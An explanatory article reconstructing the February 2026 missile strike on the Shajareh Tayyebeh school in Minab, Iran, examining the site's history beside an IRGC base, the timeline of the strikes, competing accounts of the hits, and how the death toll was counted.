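# The 28 February 2026 strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran

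## What was the school, and what stood next to it?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. In September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, made up of independent investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, said it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

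The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), in a building that had once belonged to the base. Much of the later argument about the strike stems from this history, including the suspicion that American planners used an outdated record of the site.

### Minab and the start of the war

Minab has about 80,000 residents, according to Femena's *The children of Minab Report* (2026). It is in Hormozgan, the Iranian province on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which ships leave the Persian Gulf. The strait is about 16 miles (26 km) from the city, the Associated Press reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. A Baluch human rights group told the agency that most people in Minab are Baluch, a mainly Sunni minority that often faces repression from Iran's Shia-led government.

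Militaries build bases on coasts like this one. The IRGC is a military force separate from Iran's regular army and answers to the supreme leader. According to Al Jazeera (2026), its navy relies on fast boats, drones and missile platforms along the shore to threaten shipping and hostile warships. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American military operations in the Middle East. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US military's records on foreign sites, including a database of thousands of potential targets described in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

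In January, Iranian security forces violently put down anti-government protests, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. The United States and Iran negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme in February, but the talks ended when the United States and Israel attacked. US officials put the first strikes at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week, so the children were in class.

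### From headquarters to classrooms

Iranian forces used the site as a base during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, and CIA documents from that decade refer to a possible military support facility in Minab, according to Samaneh Moafi's interview in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Moafi is assistant director of research at Forensic Architecture, a group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that reconstructs attacks from images, maps and testimony. Shiva Amelirad, who represents a federation of Iranian teachers' unions abroad, told Amnesty International that the school building had been the compound's command headquarters.

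A satellite image from 20 October 2013 that Amnesty analysed shows the future school inside a single walled compound with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance.

Builders then walled off the north-eastern corner of the compound, but researchers disagree about when. Human Rights Watch (2026) dated the new inner wall to between February and September 2016. Reuters, in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found the building already walled off in imagery from mid-2015. The Washington Post also dated the wall to 2015, and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The researchers did not all use the same images, and the work may have been done in stages; either would explain the different dates. The wall was up by 28 October 2016 at the latest. In an image from that day, Amnesty found that walls separated two buildings from the rest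 of the compound and that the new plot had three gates. Even if the wall went up on the latest of these dates, the school had been behind it for more than nine years at the time of the strike.

Human Rights Watch found that the school's new entrance opened onto the street and had no security post, so children could reach the classrooms without crossing military ground. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building also disappeared in 2016.

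After that, the plot looked more and more like a school from above. By August 2017 it had a cleared front and a marked football pitch. By 2018 the walls were blue and pink, which Moafi interprets as marking the boys' and girls' sections. These changes don't show exactly when teaching began, and Amnesty could not determine when the conversion took place. The Associated Press dated the conversion to more than a decade before the strike.

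In the rest of the base, more walls separated a medical clinic from neighbouring buildings in 2022 or 2023. The IRGC navy's health command ran the clinic, called the Shahid Absalan Specialist Clinic. Iranian state media reported that Hossein Salami, then the IRGC's commander-in-chief, opened it in January 2025. Human Rights Watch found that more of the base was partitioned between 2022 and 2024 and that new gates were added. It counted at least seven entrances besides the school's in an image taken nine days before the strike.

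A sign at the southern gate carried the IRGC's logo and read "Cultural and Educational Complex". The clinic had its own sign 60 metres to the north, and at the main gate the logo appeared beside a word that means "barracks" or "unit". Moafi's team also identified a café, a supermarket and a car wash close to the school, as well as a cultural centre where pupils held award ceremonies. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian deaths in war, quotes the Iranian news agency ISNA in its record of the strike. ISNA also listed a car repair shop and a workshop for furniture and household appliances.

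### Two schools in one building

Shajareh Tayyebeh taught both boys and girls, though news reports usually call it a girls' school. The building had two storeys, with boys on the ground floor and girls above them. Each section had its own courtyard and principal.

The building seems to have housed two formally separate schools, one for girls and one for boys. Reuters found archived pages from the school network's website that list both under this name in Minab. The girls' address was "Resalat Blvd, Alley No. 9, behind Asef Brigade", and the boys' school appeared to share it. Asef, or Asif, is the name of the IRGC missile unit next door. A photograph in a local business listing shows the alley with a sign for the girls' school, and the press named the whole building after that school.

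Iranian officials and state media helped to establish the label "girls' school". In *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* (2026), Solmaz Eikdar of the news site IranWire observed that they stressed this description from the first hours until the funerals. Eikdar asked why boys were there at all, since Iran strictly segregates its schools by sex, and gave this as one of several reasons to question the official story. The archived listings provide an ordinary explanation for the boys' presence. The label is also misleading because, by the Minab prosecutor's count, more boys than girls died (73 against 47).

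Reuters examined a version of the school's website archived in 2025. It carried dozens of photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, working and playing, under the motto "Today I learn; tomorrow we build." Forensic Architecture used the published photographs and videos, some of them only weeks old when the war began, to build a navigable digital model of the interior. Moafi said that the team checked every room and found none with a hidden use. A school chooses which pictures of itself to publish, so the model alone cannot rule out a hidden use. Human Rights Watch also found no evidence of military use in satellite images and footage of the aftermath, though it had been unable to interview witnesses.

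Amelirad told the Associated Press that Shajareh Tayyebeh, which means "Good Tree", was one of more than 30 schools of that name, set up for the children of families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions. Most Iranian schools follow state guidelines, but in Amelirad's view these were more openly devoted to passing on the IRGC's outlook. Reuters counted 59 schools in the wider network, the IRGC-affiliated Persian Gulf Martyrs' Cultural Educational Institute. That figure may be higher because the network can include schools with other names.

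Local sources told Eikdar that anyone could register at the school, though children of IRGC navy personnel in the province had priority. Amnesty's contacts said the pupils came from both IRGC families and poorer local ones, some of them Baluch, and one contact said many travelled in from surrounding villages. The size of the school is uncertain. A spokesman for Iran's Education Ministry gave 264 pupils, while Minab's prosecutor had given a total enrolment of 170, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), a statement by a human rights organisation that monitors Iran.

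### Was the base still in use?

Amnesty identified the neighbouring compound as belonging to the Seyyed al-Shohada Asif Missile Brigade, a unit of the IRGC navy responsible for coastal defence in southern Iran. Al Jazeera reported that the brigade had its headquarters there and was one of the navy's most important strike forces. It is much less clear what the brigade's members were doing on the site in February 2026, and the two most confident accounts come from officials with a stake in the matter.

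Minab's mayor said that the base had closed about 15 years earlier, which would be around 2011, and that all military personnel had moved out. Satellite images suggest that the IRGC did not abandon the site then. The image from October 2013 still shows guard posts and a controlled entrance, and one from 1 December 2025 shows extended walls, new gates and what Amnesty took to be two new guard positions in the IRGC's part of the site. These features do not prove that a missile brigade was operating there, since guards can also watch over a clinic or a half-empty barracks.

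By contrast, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 19 May 2026 that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", and that this made the American investigation more complex than usual, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the claim a "baseless fabrication" the same day, The Jerusalem Post reported. Cooper commanded the forces under investigation, and in the exchanges the Examiner reported, he cited no images or documents to support his claim.

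Researchers without such a stake have been more cautious. Forensic Architecture judged that the brigade's operations at the site were probably administrative. *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026), by the Arab fact-checking organisation Misbar, says the complex was believed to house civil services for the navy's staff, though there was a drone runway nearby. Human Rights Watch wrote that the extent of military use, and what the IRGC might have stored there, was "not immediately apparent". Reuters could not confirm that the IRGC was still using the base when the missiles hit. According to Reuters, Iranian state media place one of the IRGC's largest missile bases in Minab, but that description does not identify this compound.

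On the day of the strike, a Telegram user who said he came from Minab wrote that an IRGC munitions warehouse stood behind the school. Five minutes later he blamed Israel for the attack. The Insider traced the account's earlier posts and found them consistent with someone who lived in the city. His claim is weak evidence of a warehouse, but it is a reason not to rule one out.

The visible evidence best fits an administrative base, a brigade headquarters that was still guarded but had given up one corner to a school and another to a clinic. If so, Cooper's "active" could be accurate, but "cruise missile base" would be misleading, because a missile brigade's offices need not contain missiles. However, satellite images cannot show what is in a storeroom, and foreign investigators have had no access to the site.

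### Inside the compound or beside it?

Accounts of the strike differ on whether the school was inside the IRGC compound or next to it. Hengaw described it as near a navy base and, later in the same document, as within a compound of IRGC facilities. The Associated Press concluded from satellite images and open-source maps that the school was within the same walled compound as the base. Amnesty and Reuters called it adjacent. Human Rights Watch put it on the compound's "interior border".

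Sources differ on whether the school was inside the compound mostly because they use different boundaries. The school was in the north-eastern corner of the 2013 perimeter, but an inner wall dating from 2015 or 2016 put it on a separate plot with its own doors to the street. Some maps still show the older arrangement, and Eikdar found the school's location marked on them as the Sayyid al-Shuhada Barracks. Later partitions also made "the compound" ambiguous, since it can mean the barracks alone or all the neighbouring IRGC properties, including the clinic and cultural centre.

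Reported distances vary for a similar reason. Amnesty measured about 74 metres from the school to the nearest building in the targeted compound. Middle East Eye measured around 200 metres to two buildings it had identified as IRGC sites.

In the political argument, Cooper's phrase "on a base" makes the strike sound like a difficult decision, while "beside a base" makes it sound like an obvious failure to check what was there. Human Rights Watch assumed for the sake of argument that the school was inside the naval compound, and still concluded that its location alone did not make it a lawful target. Whether Iran should have put a school there is a separate legal question.

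## What happened in Minab on 28 February 2026?

Missiles hit the school and the base beside it in two waves. The first began at about 11:20 a.m., lasted between one and two minutes and brought down about half of the school. The second came in the early afternoon, while families and rescuers were searching the rubble, and hit the clinic and at least two buildings on the base. Two missiles probably hit the school, both in the first wave and less than a minute apart, though the evidence does not quite rule out a gap of several minutes.

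Most of the testimony comes from interviews in Iranian media, which the state controls, and Iran's foreign ministry released the most useful footage of the strikes. Investigators abroad have checked the footage against satellite images but have had little chance to question witnesses. Amnesty International analysed 28 videos and 30 photographs but could interview only a teacher, a Minab resident and a Baluch human rights defender, all outside Iran.

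### The morning

The strike came during Ramadan. In AFP's *Iranian parents still gripped by grief, six months after school strike* (2026), Masoumeh Zakeri recalled that she last saw her nine-year-old daughter, Motahreh, when she tucked her into bed after a meal shortly before dawn, ahead of the day's fast.

Samaneh Kamali, a teacher, told ISNA (2026) that lessons began at 7:30. Kamali survived because she had left for the hospital after her uncle's wife died that morning. A colleague had taken her class.

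The first strikes on Iran began at about 9:45, and the news from Tehran reached the staff some time later. Nasim Neyestani, who taught second grade, feared wider attacks and urged the principal to cancel classes and call the parents, her mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neyestani died in the strike, and her mother heard this account from other staff. The newspaper says the news arrived at around 9:00, which is too early if the bombing began at 9:45.

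The school closed between about 10:45 and 11:00. Atena Gol-Azin, a fifth-grader, told Hazrati (2026), a reporter for the Iranian newspaper Etemad, that her teacher dismissed the class at 10:45 and went to phone the parents. Zahra, a sixth-grader, said the teachers came out of a meeting and, when pupils asked why they were being sent home, told them to go and watch the news. Parents remember the calls coming at about 11:00. Marzieh Ashna, who had a son and a daughter at the school, heard from her son's teacher first and from her daughter's teacher a few minutes later.

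That left very little time. According to Airwars, many bereaved parents said the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice, and some families lived far away. Not everyone in Minab felt in danger. Kamali remembers telling other mourners that there might be war in Tehran but never in Minab. Atena's younger brother Arash, a second-grader, had gone with his class to a play centre that morning, but they could not get in. His mother says they went back into the school building at about 11:15.

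It is unclear how many children were still inside when the missiles hit. Kamali and Hazrati both put enrolment at 403, compared with the Education Ministry's 264. Hazrati's figure includes 43 preschoolers. When Kamali saw the smoke, she assumed all the children had gone home.

### The first wave

Forensic Architecture and Sky News produced the most detailed reconstruction of the strike. On 15 June, Sky News published an investigation that included a 3D reconstruction of the site. It also sent the journalist Dominic Waghorn to Minab for a film due in July. Sky (2026) called this the first reporting on the ground there by Western journalists. Forensic Architecture had supplied some of the research and published its own report in July.

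Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that nine strikes landed over a minute and a half, starting at around 11:20. She said the first landed 130 metres from the school and the fourth hit the school 10 seconds later. A nine-year-old called Mohammad Taha was playing in the yard when the first missile landed, Moafi said, and had run to his classroom for safety by the time the school was hit.

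The team's digital model of the interior could not show the order of the strikes, so researchers needed film of them. In *Two Waves of Bombing*, the investigative group Bellingcat explains how it worked out the order using two videos from Iran's foreign ministry. It located buildings, trees and a water tower from the first video on satellite images, then drew lines of sight back to the camera's position, most likely an electricity substation just over 2.5 kilometres south-east of the school. It could then match each explosion to a place on the ground.

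The first explosion comes five seconds into the video and the fourth at 14 seconds, in the area immediately around the school. That gap of nine seconds is close to Forensic Architecture's figure of ten. Bellingcat counted at least ten impacts in 50 seconds, while Forensic Architecture counted nine in about 90. The two groups probably worked from the same footage, in which case their agreement shows that they read the video correctly but is not independent evidence of what happened.

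Bellingcat was also more cautious about the fourth explosion. Another damaged building stands about 100 metres from the school, and the group could not tell from the film which of the two the missile hit. It asked the ministry for a longer version but received no reply before publication. The order of the strikes is fairly secure, but the claim that the fourth one hit the school needs other evidence. Several survivors provide some, describing a nearby blast followed within seconds by the collapse of their building.

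Bellingcat estimated the time of day from the direction of shadows, which depends on the place, date and time. The shadows in the first video fit a time between 10:30 and 11:30, as do those in a separate clip of the school smouldering after it was hit.

Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher injured in the yard, put the strike at 11:16, Hazrati at 11:20, Arash's mother at 11:21 and Kamali at 11:22. The New York Times reported that social media users began posting about the strikes just after 11:30.

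Some reports put the strike earlier. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, gave about 10:00, but Al Jazeera's *Iran girls’ school targeting likely ‘deliberate’* (2026) describes a satellite image from 10:23 in which the school is still intact. Al Jazeera and IranWire both gave 10:45, though IranWire got the date wrong by two days. A strike at 10:45 would fit the satellite image but not the parents' memory of calls at 11:00. Reporters may have confused the strike with the start of the closure, which Atena put at 10:45.

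### What collapsed

The explosion destroyed roughly the south-western half of the building. Much of the upper floor fell onto the ground floor, and Amnesty described the roof as "pancaked". Zahra told Hazrati that the stairs were gone and that she climbed down over the debris. When Hazrati visited in April, a few upstairs classrooms remained, but they were practically unreachable without stairs. The walls of the preschool room on the ground floor were still standing but full of holes, and the room had no windows.

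Reuters inferred from photographs of debris-covered desks that the boys' school was on the side that did not collapse, but this is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The two schools were on separate floors, and Mohammadreza Ahmadi, Marzieh Ashna's husband, said his daughter's classroom was directly above his son's in the half that was destroyed. More boys than girls also died, which would be odd if the boys' side had stayed standing. The photographs may show a room in the boys' school that survived.

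### The rescue

Ahmadi set off for the school after the call at 11:00. He heard one explosion before he reached 22 Bahman Square and another when he got there. The traffic stopped, so he left his car and ran. Red Crescent workers were already at the school when he arrived, and he remembers them bringing equipment to cut the steel bars in the heavy old concrete. At about noon his wife learned that their nine-year-old son, Sobhan, was dead. Rescuers found their seven-year-old daughter, Hanieh, at 11 that night. Another mother told the family that Sobhan had been about to leave with her when he turned back for his sister.

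Atena's brother Arash came upstairs to her. She asked him to wait while she fetched her bag, but he wanted to go on ahead. After the second blast a bookcase fell on her and a friend. She got out through the boys' entrance without finding Arash and rang her mother to say that he was still inside. Two days later her father told her that Arash had died.

An early video described by New Lines Magazine shows a large crowd outside the partly collapsed building as smoke comes off its walls. Other videos show families and aid workers digging, and Forensic Architecture dated these to between about 12:30 and 13:15. Rescuers were still finding children alive at that stage, including 11-year-old Parastesh Zaeri. Nine-year-old Fatemeh Habashi was unconscious when they reached her. By her account, which Airwars quotes from an Iranian news site, they thought she was dead and were about to put her in a body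 bag. Her uncle argued with them, and after a few minutes she moved a leg. She spent about a month in hospital.

Several accounts describe teachers shielding children with their bodies. Rescuers found Fatemeh Shahdadi, who taught physical education, holding a child who was still alive, according to her family and a local social media channel. The boys' principal, Pouran Gholipour, was among the last they found, and her brother said she had two pupils in her arms.

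News spread slowly. Kamali said mobile phone service was down until nightfall, and many relatives believed she was under the rubble. Moafi's team found the first Iranian news reports at about 13:45. The reports described an attack on a girls' school and gave a death toll of five, which was expected to rise.

Arash's father said it took nearly 30 hours to clear the rubble. The hospital ran short of body bags. The morgue filled up, so a shrimp farmer on the coast lent his cold store. Some families waited much longer. Khadija Ahmedizadeh, Mohammad Taha's mother, told Sky News that a month passed before officials told her they had found her son. She spent the night after his burial at the cemetery because he had been afraid of the dark.

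### The second wave

The foreign ministry's second video shows three missiles coming down on the clinic and on two buildings inside the base. The video, filmed from about two kilometres away, covers only the southern part of the site. Bellingcat found that a clip published by Iranian media in early March shows one of the three impacts from another angle. The shadows in that clip fit a time between 13:30 and 14:30. If the first wave came at about 11:20, the second came more than two hours later. Timelines usually put the second wave at about 14:30.

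Families and rescuers were still at the school when the second wave came, according to Moafi. She argued that the first news reports had given American forces "ample opportunity" to reassess before they fired again. Her argument is stronger if the second wave came at 14:30, because 13:30 would have been before the reports she cited. However, people had been posting about the strikes since 11:30. The timing does not show whether anyone in the American chain of command saw the reports or posts.

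The clinic may also have been damaged in the morning. Kamali heard people in the street say that missiles had hit the clinic, the car wash and some sheds, and nobody mentioned the school. She said another explosion threw her car up and down as she drove past the clinic. A pharmacy technician from the clinic was among the dead. Bystanders could have misjudged where the smoke was coming from, but Bellingcat's video of a missile hitting the clinic in the afternoon does not rule out earlier damage.

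Estimates of the wider damage vary. Human Rights Watch found direct hits on at least eight structures, including the school. Reuters counted at least six damaged buildings besides the school, which was the northernmost, and Amnesty counted 12. The UN fact-finding mission identified seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). These counts aren't directly comparable, because one explosion can damage several buildings and several missiles can hit the same one. Even so, seven detonation points are hard to reconcile with the roughly ten explosions in the first video, unless some missiles landed very close together.

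### How many times did missiles hit the school?

Many accounts describe the attack as a "double tap", a second strike on a place already hit, often while survivors or rescuers are there. Middle East Eye published the most influential version on 4 March, based on accounts from two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved father. In this version, a missile hit the school, the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and phoned their parents, and a second missile then hit the prayer room. The father said that the school called to tell him his daughter had survived the first strike, and that the second killed her before he arrived. At least one of the medics was repeating what survivors had told him.

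Other witnesses and investigators describe a much shorter gap, and Iranian officials speak of three hits.

| Account | What the missiles hit | Time between hits |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, in YAC News | The lower floor, then the upper floor | "Brief interval" |
| Fooziyeh Zakeri, injured teacher, in Airwars | The school steps, then the building | Less than a minute |
| Zahra, pupil, in Hazrati | First blast broke windows; second brought down the corridor | A few seconds |
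| Samaneh Kamali, teacher who was nearby, in ISNA | First blast at an unstated place; second on the school | 25 seconds |
| Medics and a father, in Middle East Eye | The school, then the prayer room | Long enough to phone parents |
| Education Ministry spokesman, in Airwars | The school, three times | Not given |

On this evidence alone, it is possible that only one of the two missiles hit the school. A blast 130 metres away could break a classroom window, so Zahra's "first missile" may be the first strike in Forensic Architecture's sequence and her "second" the one that hit the school. Kamali's account also fits that reading.

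Zakeri, who was standing in the yard, gave a different account, saying the first missile struck the school's steps. Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* noted a hole in the part of the school still standing, similar to the holes missiles had made in other buildings on the site. One missile could hardly have made that hole and also brought down the other half of the building. Together with the UN mission's finding, this makes two hits more likely than one.

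Timing is the weakest part of the prayer-room account. If the first wave was over in 90 seconds, the school had no time to gather the survivors, ring their parents and wait for them to set out. But the school had been ringing parents since about 11:00 because the war had started. Sky News heard the same from survivors and staff, according to The Siasat Daily's *Report reveals horrors of US missile strike on school in Iran’s Minab*. People who retold the story in the following days could easily have placed those calls after the first missile. The early calls also explain why parents were among the dead. Kamali's brother-in-law had come to collect his son and was leaving with a taxi driver when the second explosion killed him.

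Part of the story is probably true. Hazrati also reported that children had taken shelter in the prayer hall, and the UN mission found that the second missile hit the upper floor after children had moved there. Habashi said she heard a frightening noise and was trying to get upstairs when the school was hit. Children can run a long way in half a minute, so these accounts don't require a long pause between the missiles. Experts also told the Associated Press in March that the school was probably hit amid a quick succession of bombs (*New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school*).

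The father's account is still hard to dismiss, because he described a call about a strike that had already happened. The explosion near the clinic also seems to have come after the first volley, since Kamali had had time to get into her car and drive there. The ministry's first video covers less than the 90 seconds in Forensic Architecture's reconstruction, so it could not show a missile that arrived five minutes later. An uncut recording of the morning would probably settle the question, but none is public.

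The officials' count of three hits may include one outside the school. Hazrati wrote that three missiles hit "the site", meaning the school and the pharmacy next to it. Two hits on the school and one on the pharmacy would fit both the officials' total and the UN mission's finding.

There is no good evidence that a missile hit the school again in the afternoon. The second video does not show the northern end of the site, so it cannot rule out another hit, but the survivors and parents who spoke to ISNA and Etemad describe none. The afternoon wave was a double tap in a broader sense, because it hit the same small group of buildings again while people were digging for children at one end.

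## How many people were killed, and why do the counts differ?

The best-supported figure is 156 dead, which Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, announced in April. It is made up of 120 pupils, 26 school staff, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. It replaced an earlier official total of 168, which Iranian state media still use. Airwars, which worked from names, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children.

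No outside investigator is known to have examined the bodies or forensic records, so every count relies at least partly on Iranian officials and media. But most of the differences between the counts have ordinary explanations.

### The first days

Hengaw recorded the official death toll rising on 28 February from five in the first reports to 108 by the evening. The Journal reported that the Iranian Red Crescent called all 108 "student martyrs". But a Minab resident told the Associated Press that doctors at the hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies that night, and thought this was probably an undercount. If the official figure came from the hospital, it was a count of bodies, probably including those of some teachers or parents.

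Local officials gave conflicting death tolls on 1 March. The prosecutor reported 148 dead and later 165, all described as students. Late that night, the governor of Minab, Mohammad Radmehr, still put the toll at 155, according to EghtesadOnline's *Death Toll from Attack on Minab School Rises to 155* (2026). Officials then settled on 168. The highest figure in wide use, "at least 175", appears in Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* and other reports from March, but it seems to have no published breakdown.

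| Date | Who gave the figure | Dead | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | State media | 5, 24, 40, 53, 65, then 85 | Hengaw |
| 28 February, evening | Officials and the Red Crescent | 108 "students" | Hengaw, The Journal |
| 1 March | Prosecutor | 148 "students" | Hengaw |
| 1 March | Education Ministry | 149 "students" | Airwars |
| 1 March, evening | Prosecutor | 165 "students" | Hengaw |
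| 1 March, late evening | Governor of Minab | 155 | EghtesadOnline |
| By 3 March | Education officials and Fars News Agency | 168 | Eikdar |
| March | Press reports | At least 175 | Middle East Eye |
| 9 April | Prosecutor | 156 | Airwars |

The number of injured varied less. The prosecutor and the governor both gave 95, and Airwars puts it between 95 and 111.

Many reports presented a total death toll as the number of children killed. On 4 March a panel of UN experts, separate from the fact-finding mission, cited reports that more than 160 children had died, according to TimesLIVE (2026). The official total at the time was 168 people, including teachers and parents.

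### Working through the 156

By 3 March, the day of the mass funeral, Iran's judiciary had a nearly complete breakdown of the dead. Its news agency, Mizan, listed 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents, 150 people in total. The table compares this with the later counts.

| | Mizan, 3 March | Prosecutor, 9 April | Airwars, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 66 | 73 | |
| Girls | 54 | 47 | |
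| All children | 120 | 120 | 123 |
| School staff | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Parents | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Bus driver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pharmacy technician | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unborn child | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **150** | **156** | **157** |

The prosecutor's total is six higher than Mizan's because it adds three parents, the driver, the technician and the unborn child. Both counts include the same number of pupils. Officials were announcing 168 deaths on the same day that the judiciary's own agency published a list of 150.

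Mizan also mistakenly gave the number of dead pupils as 110, although 66 and 54 make 120, and Amnesty International (2026) repeated the figure as "at least 110". The introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), an investigation first published in an Iranian newspaper, also gives 168 dead, "110 of them students", but the document's title gives 167 students killed.

The split between boys and girls varied more. On the day Mizan published its figures, the newspaper Iran printed a handwritten list from Governor Radmehr with 44 boys and 76 girls, as Eikdar noted. That also makes 120. The matching totals suggest that officials had a list of dead and missing pupils early on but recorded their sex less carefully. They could have compiled the list from the school's register and from families before every body was identified.

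On 28 April, Iranian state television put the death toll at 155, according to Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026). That total was the prosecutor's breakdown without the unborn child. The prosecutor had also used the number 155, but to count the victims whom forensic staff had identified. His count excluded only Makan Nasiri, a first-grader whose body nobody had found.

### Why 168 was too high

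The early totals seem to have combined identified bodies with unidentified remains. Education officials said that only 99 of the 168 dead had been fully identified, and a ministry spokesperson said that 69 "schoolgirls" were still undergoing DNA tests, according to Middle East Eye. These two figures add up to 168. The 69 are also 41% of the total, which fits a statement by the spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. Before the tests were finished, nobody could have known that all 69 were schoolgirls, or even that they were 69 different people.

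The explosion had torn many of the bodies apart. One father recognised his son by a hand still resting on a pencil case, with the boy's name on his coloured pencils. Relatives of a pregnant teacher, Zohreh Shahriyari, identified her by a ring on a severed hand. Staff could easily have recorded parts of one person as two people, and DNA tests would later have reduced the count. This is the most likely reason the total fell from 168 to 156, but the prosecutor cited only "detailed investigations" and did not explain why he had removed 12 deaths.

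Searchers were still finding remains in July. Iranian officials said weeks of searching at and around the school had produced 62 fragments, which DNA tests matched to 32 pupils. The number of fragments is slightly uncertain because *In the rubble of Minab school, 62 body parts of 32 students* (2026), from Iran's state-run English-language channel Press TV, gives 62 in its headline and 68 in its summary. Families buried the remains at a second funeral, which Xinhua's *Minab mourns again as more victims' remains identified* (2026) also reported. The discovery did not raise the death toll, which already included these children.

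### The children who were not found

The July search found no trace of Makan Nasiri, according to Press TV's *Search finds more remains of 32 Minab school victims* (2026). His family has only a blue sweater and a sports shoe. His father and uncle had looked at every body in the morgue.

Officials disagree about whether Nasiri is the only victim still missing. On 13 September the head of Iran's Legal Medicine Organisation said that one victim remained unidentified. Nine days later, a spokesman for the judiciary in Hormozgan said that searchers had found no remains of three children: Nasiri, Masiha Salari and Amirali Jadavi. Jadavi's family had found one of his shoes.

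If there are three missing children, the prosecutor was wrong to say in April that forensic staff had identified everyone except Nasiri. Press TV's *World Children’s Day* (2026) reports that Salari "was buried in Eslamabad", but the grave could be symbolic, since officials prepared one for Nasiri too. These discrepancies don't change the death toll much, because all three boys are on Airwars' list of the dead.

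### Who could check the numbers?

Very few people outside the Iranian state could check the toll in the first weeks. Hengaw said that internet disruption had severely limited verification. Amnesty International said it could not corroborate the number of dead, but noted that the authorities had published a collage of photographs of 119 children on 7 March. By 1 March, sources in Minab had told Shiva Amelirad of the teachers' unions that at least 108 children had died. Her figure was close to the eventual 120, but it matched the number already circulating from the hospital and the Red Crescent, so it may not have been a separate count.

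Airwars did the most thorough check. Its researchers collected the names and ages of the dead from interviews with families, social media posts and news reports, and grouped relatives. One extended family lost six people, including the girls' vice-principal, her six-year-old daughter and her sister. The children were between six and 13 years old, and seven was the most common age.

The group then compared its names with the prosecutor's 156 and found other sources for 152 of them. It left two children out of its minimum count because it found no second source for them, and it counted the unnamed driver only in its upper range. The Associated Press wrote in July that there was still no public list of the dead, which is hard to reconcile with this comparison and with the list printed in March.

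Airwars' minimum of 157 therefore includes five more names than the 152 it had matched, and apparently all five are children. Two of them may be repeats. The list includes both an Amirali Jadavi and an Amir Ali Jadavi, as well as an Amir-Ghasem Zaeri and an Amir Ghasemzaei, both aged seven. If each pair is one boy, the minimum falls to 155, with 121 children. Many of the sources were Iranian news agencies, so the check was not fully independent of the state. But Airwars also found relatives' accounts and personal details for many victims, which would be very difficult to invent on such a scale.

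Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, wrote that "independent investigators" had counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of them aged six. These numbers probably came from Airwars, whose figures match all three, though such reports can give the impression that the UN fact-finding mission made its own count. A UN summary carried in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.

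The mission also counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's total. The mission could not enter Iran. Its chair, Sara Hossain, said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that it drew on interviews with 73 witnesses and on 75 government documents. These were for the whole report, which also covered the crackdown on protesters, so the mission's agreement with the prosecutor is weak evidence that his figure is right.

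On any of these counts, the strike was the deadliest reported in the war. It was also probably the deadliest American attack on civilians since 1991, when US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed more than 400 people. A 2017 American strike in Mosul, Iraq, may have killed more. The Pentagon acknowledged 105 civilian deaths there, but some local estimates were much higher. By comparison, the American strike in Kabul in August 2021, which became a scandal in the United States, killed 10 civilians.

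### How many children were at the school?

The prosecutor put enrolment at 170, so a toll of 165 would mean that almost every pupil had died. Hengaw called this "particularly striking", and it was a good reason for doubt at the time.

The 165 included adults, and the 170 may have covered only some of the pupils. *Airstrike on Girls’ School “Shajareh Tayyebeh” in Minab*, by the Baluch rights group BHRG, describes about 170 girls in the morning shift. If the prosecutor meant these girls, his figure left out the boys. The Education Ministry's 264 could then cover both the girls' and boys' sections, and the 403 in other accounts could be the full enrolment. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The 120 pupils killed would be 45% of 264 or 30% of 403.

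Some children had already left, so the share of those still inside who died must have been higher. Parents picked up 14 of Nasim Neyestani's 22 pupils in time, and the other eight died with her. Losses also varied between classes. Ten of the 15 pupils in Fatemeh Habashi's class died, though she survived, compared with two of the 12 in Zahra's sixth-grade class.

### The funeral and the photograph of the graves

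Thousands of people filled a roundabout in Minab for the funeral on 3 March. A resident told Amnesty International that the authorities had refused some Sunni Baluch families' requests for funerals in their own tradition. Officials said they would not release the children's remains until after a single state ceremony with Shia prayers. The Associated Press heard that all the parents had to take part. Officials had told them they could take the bodies back to their villages afterwards, but many chose to bury their children together.

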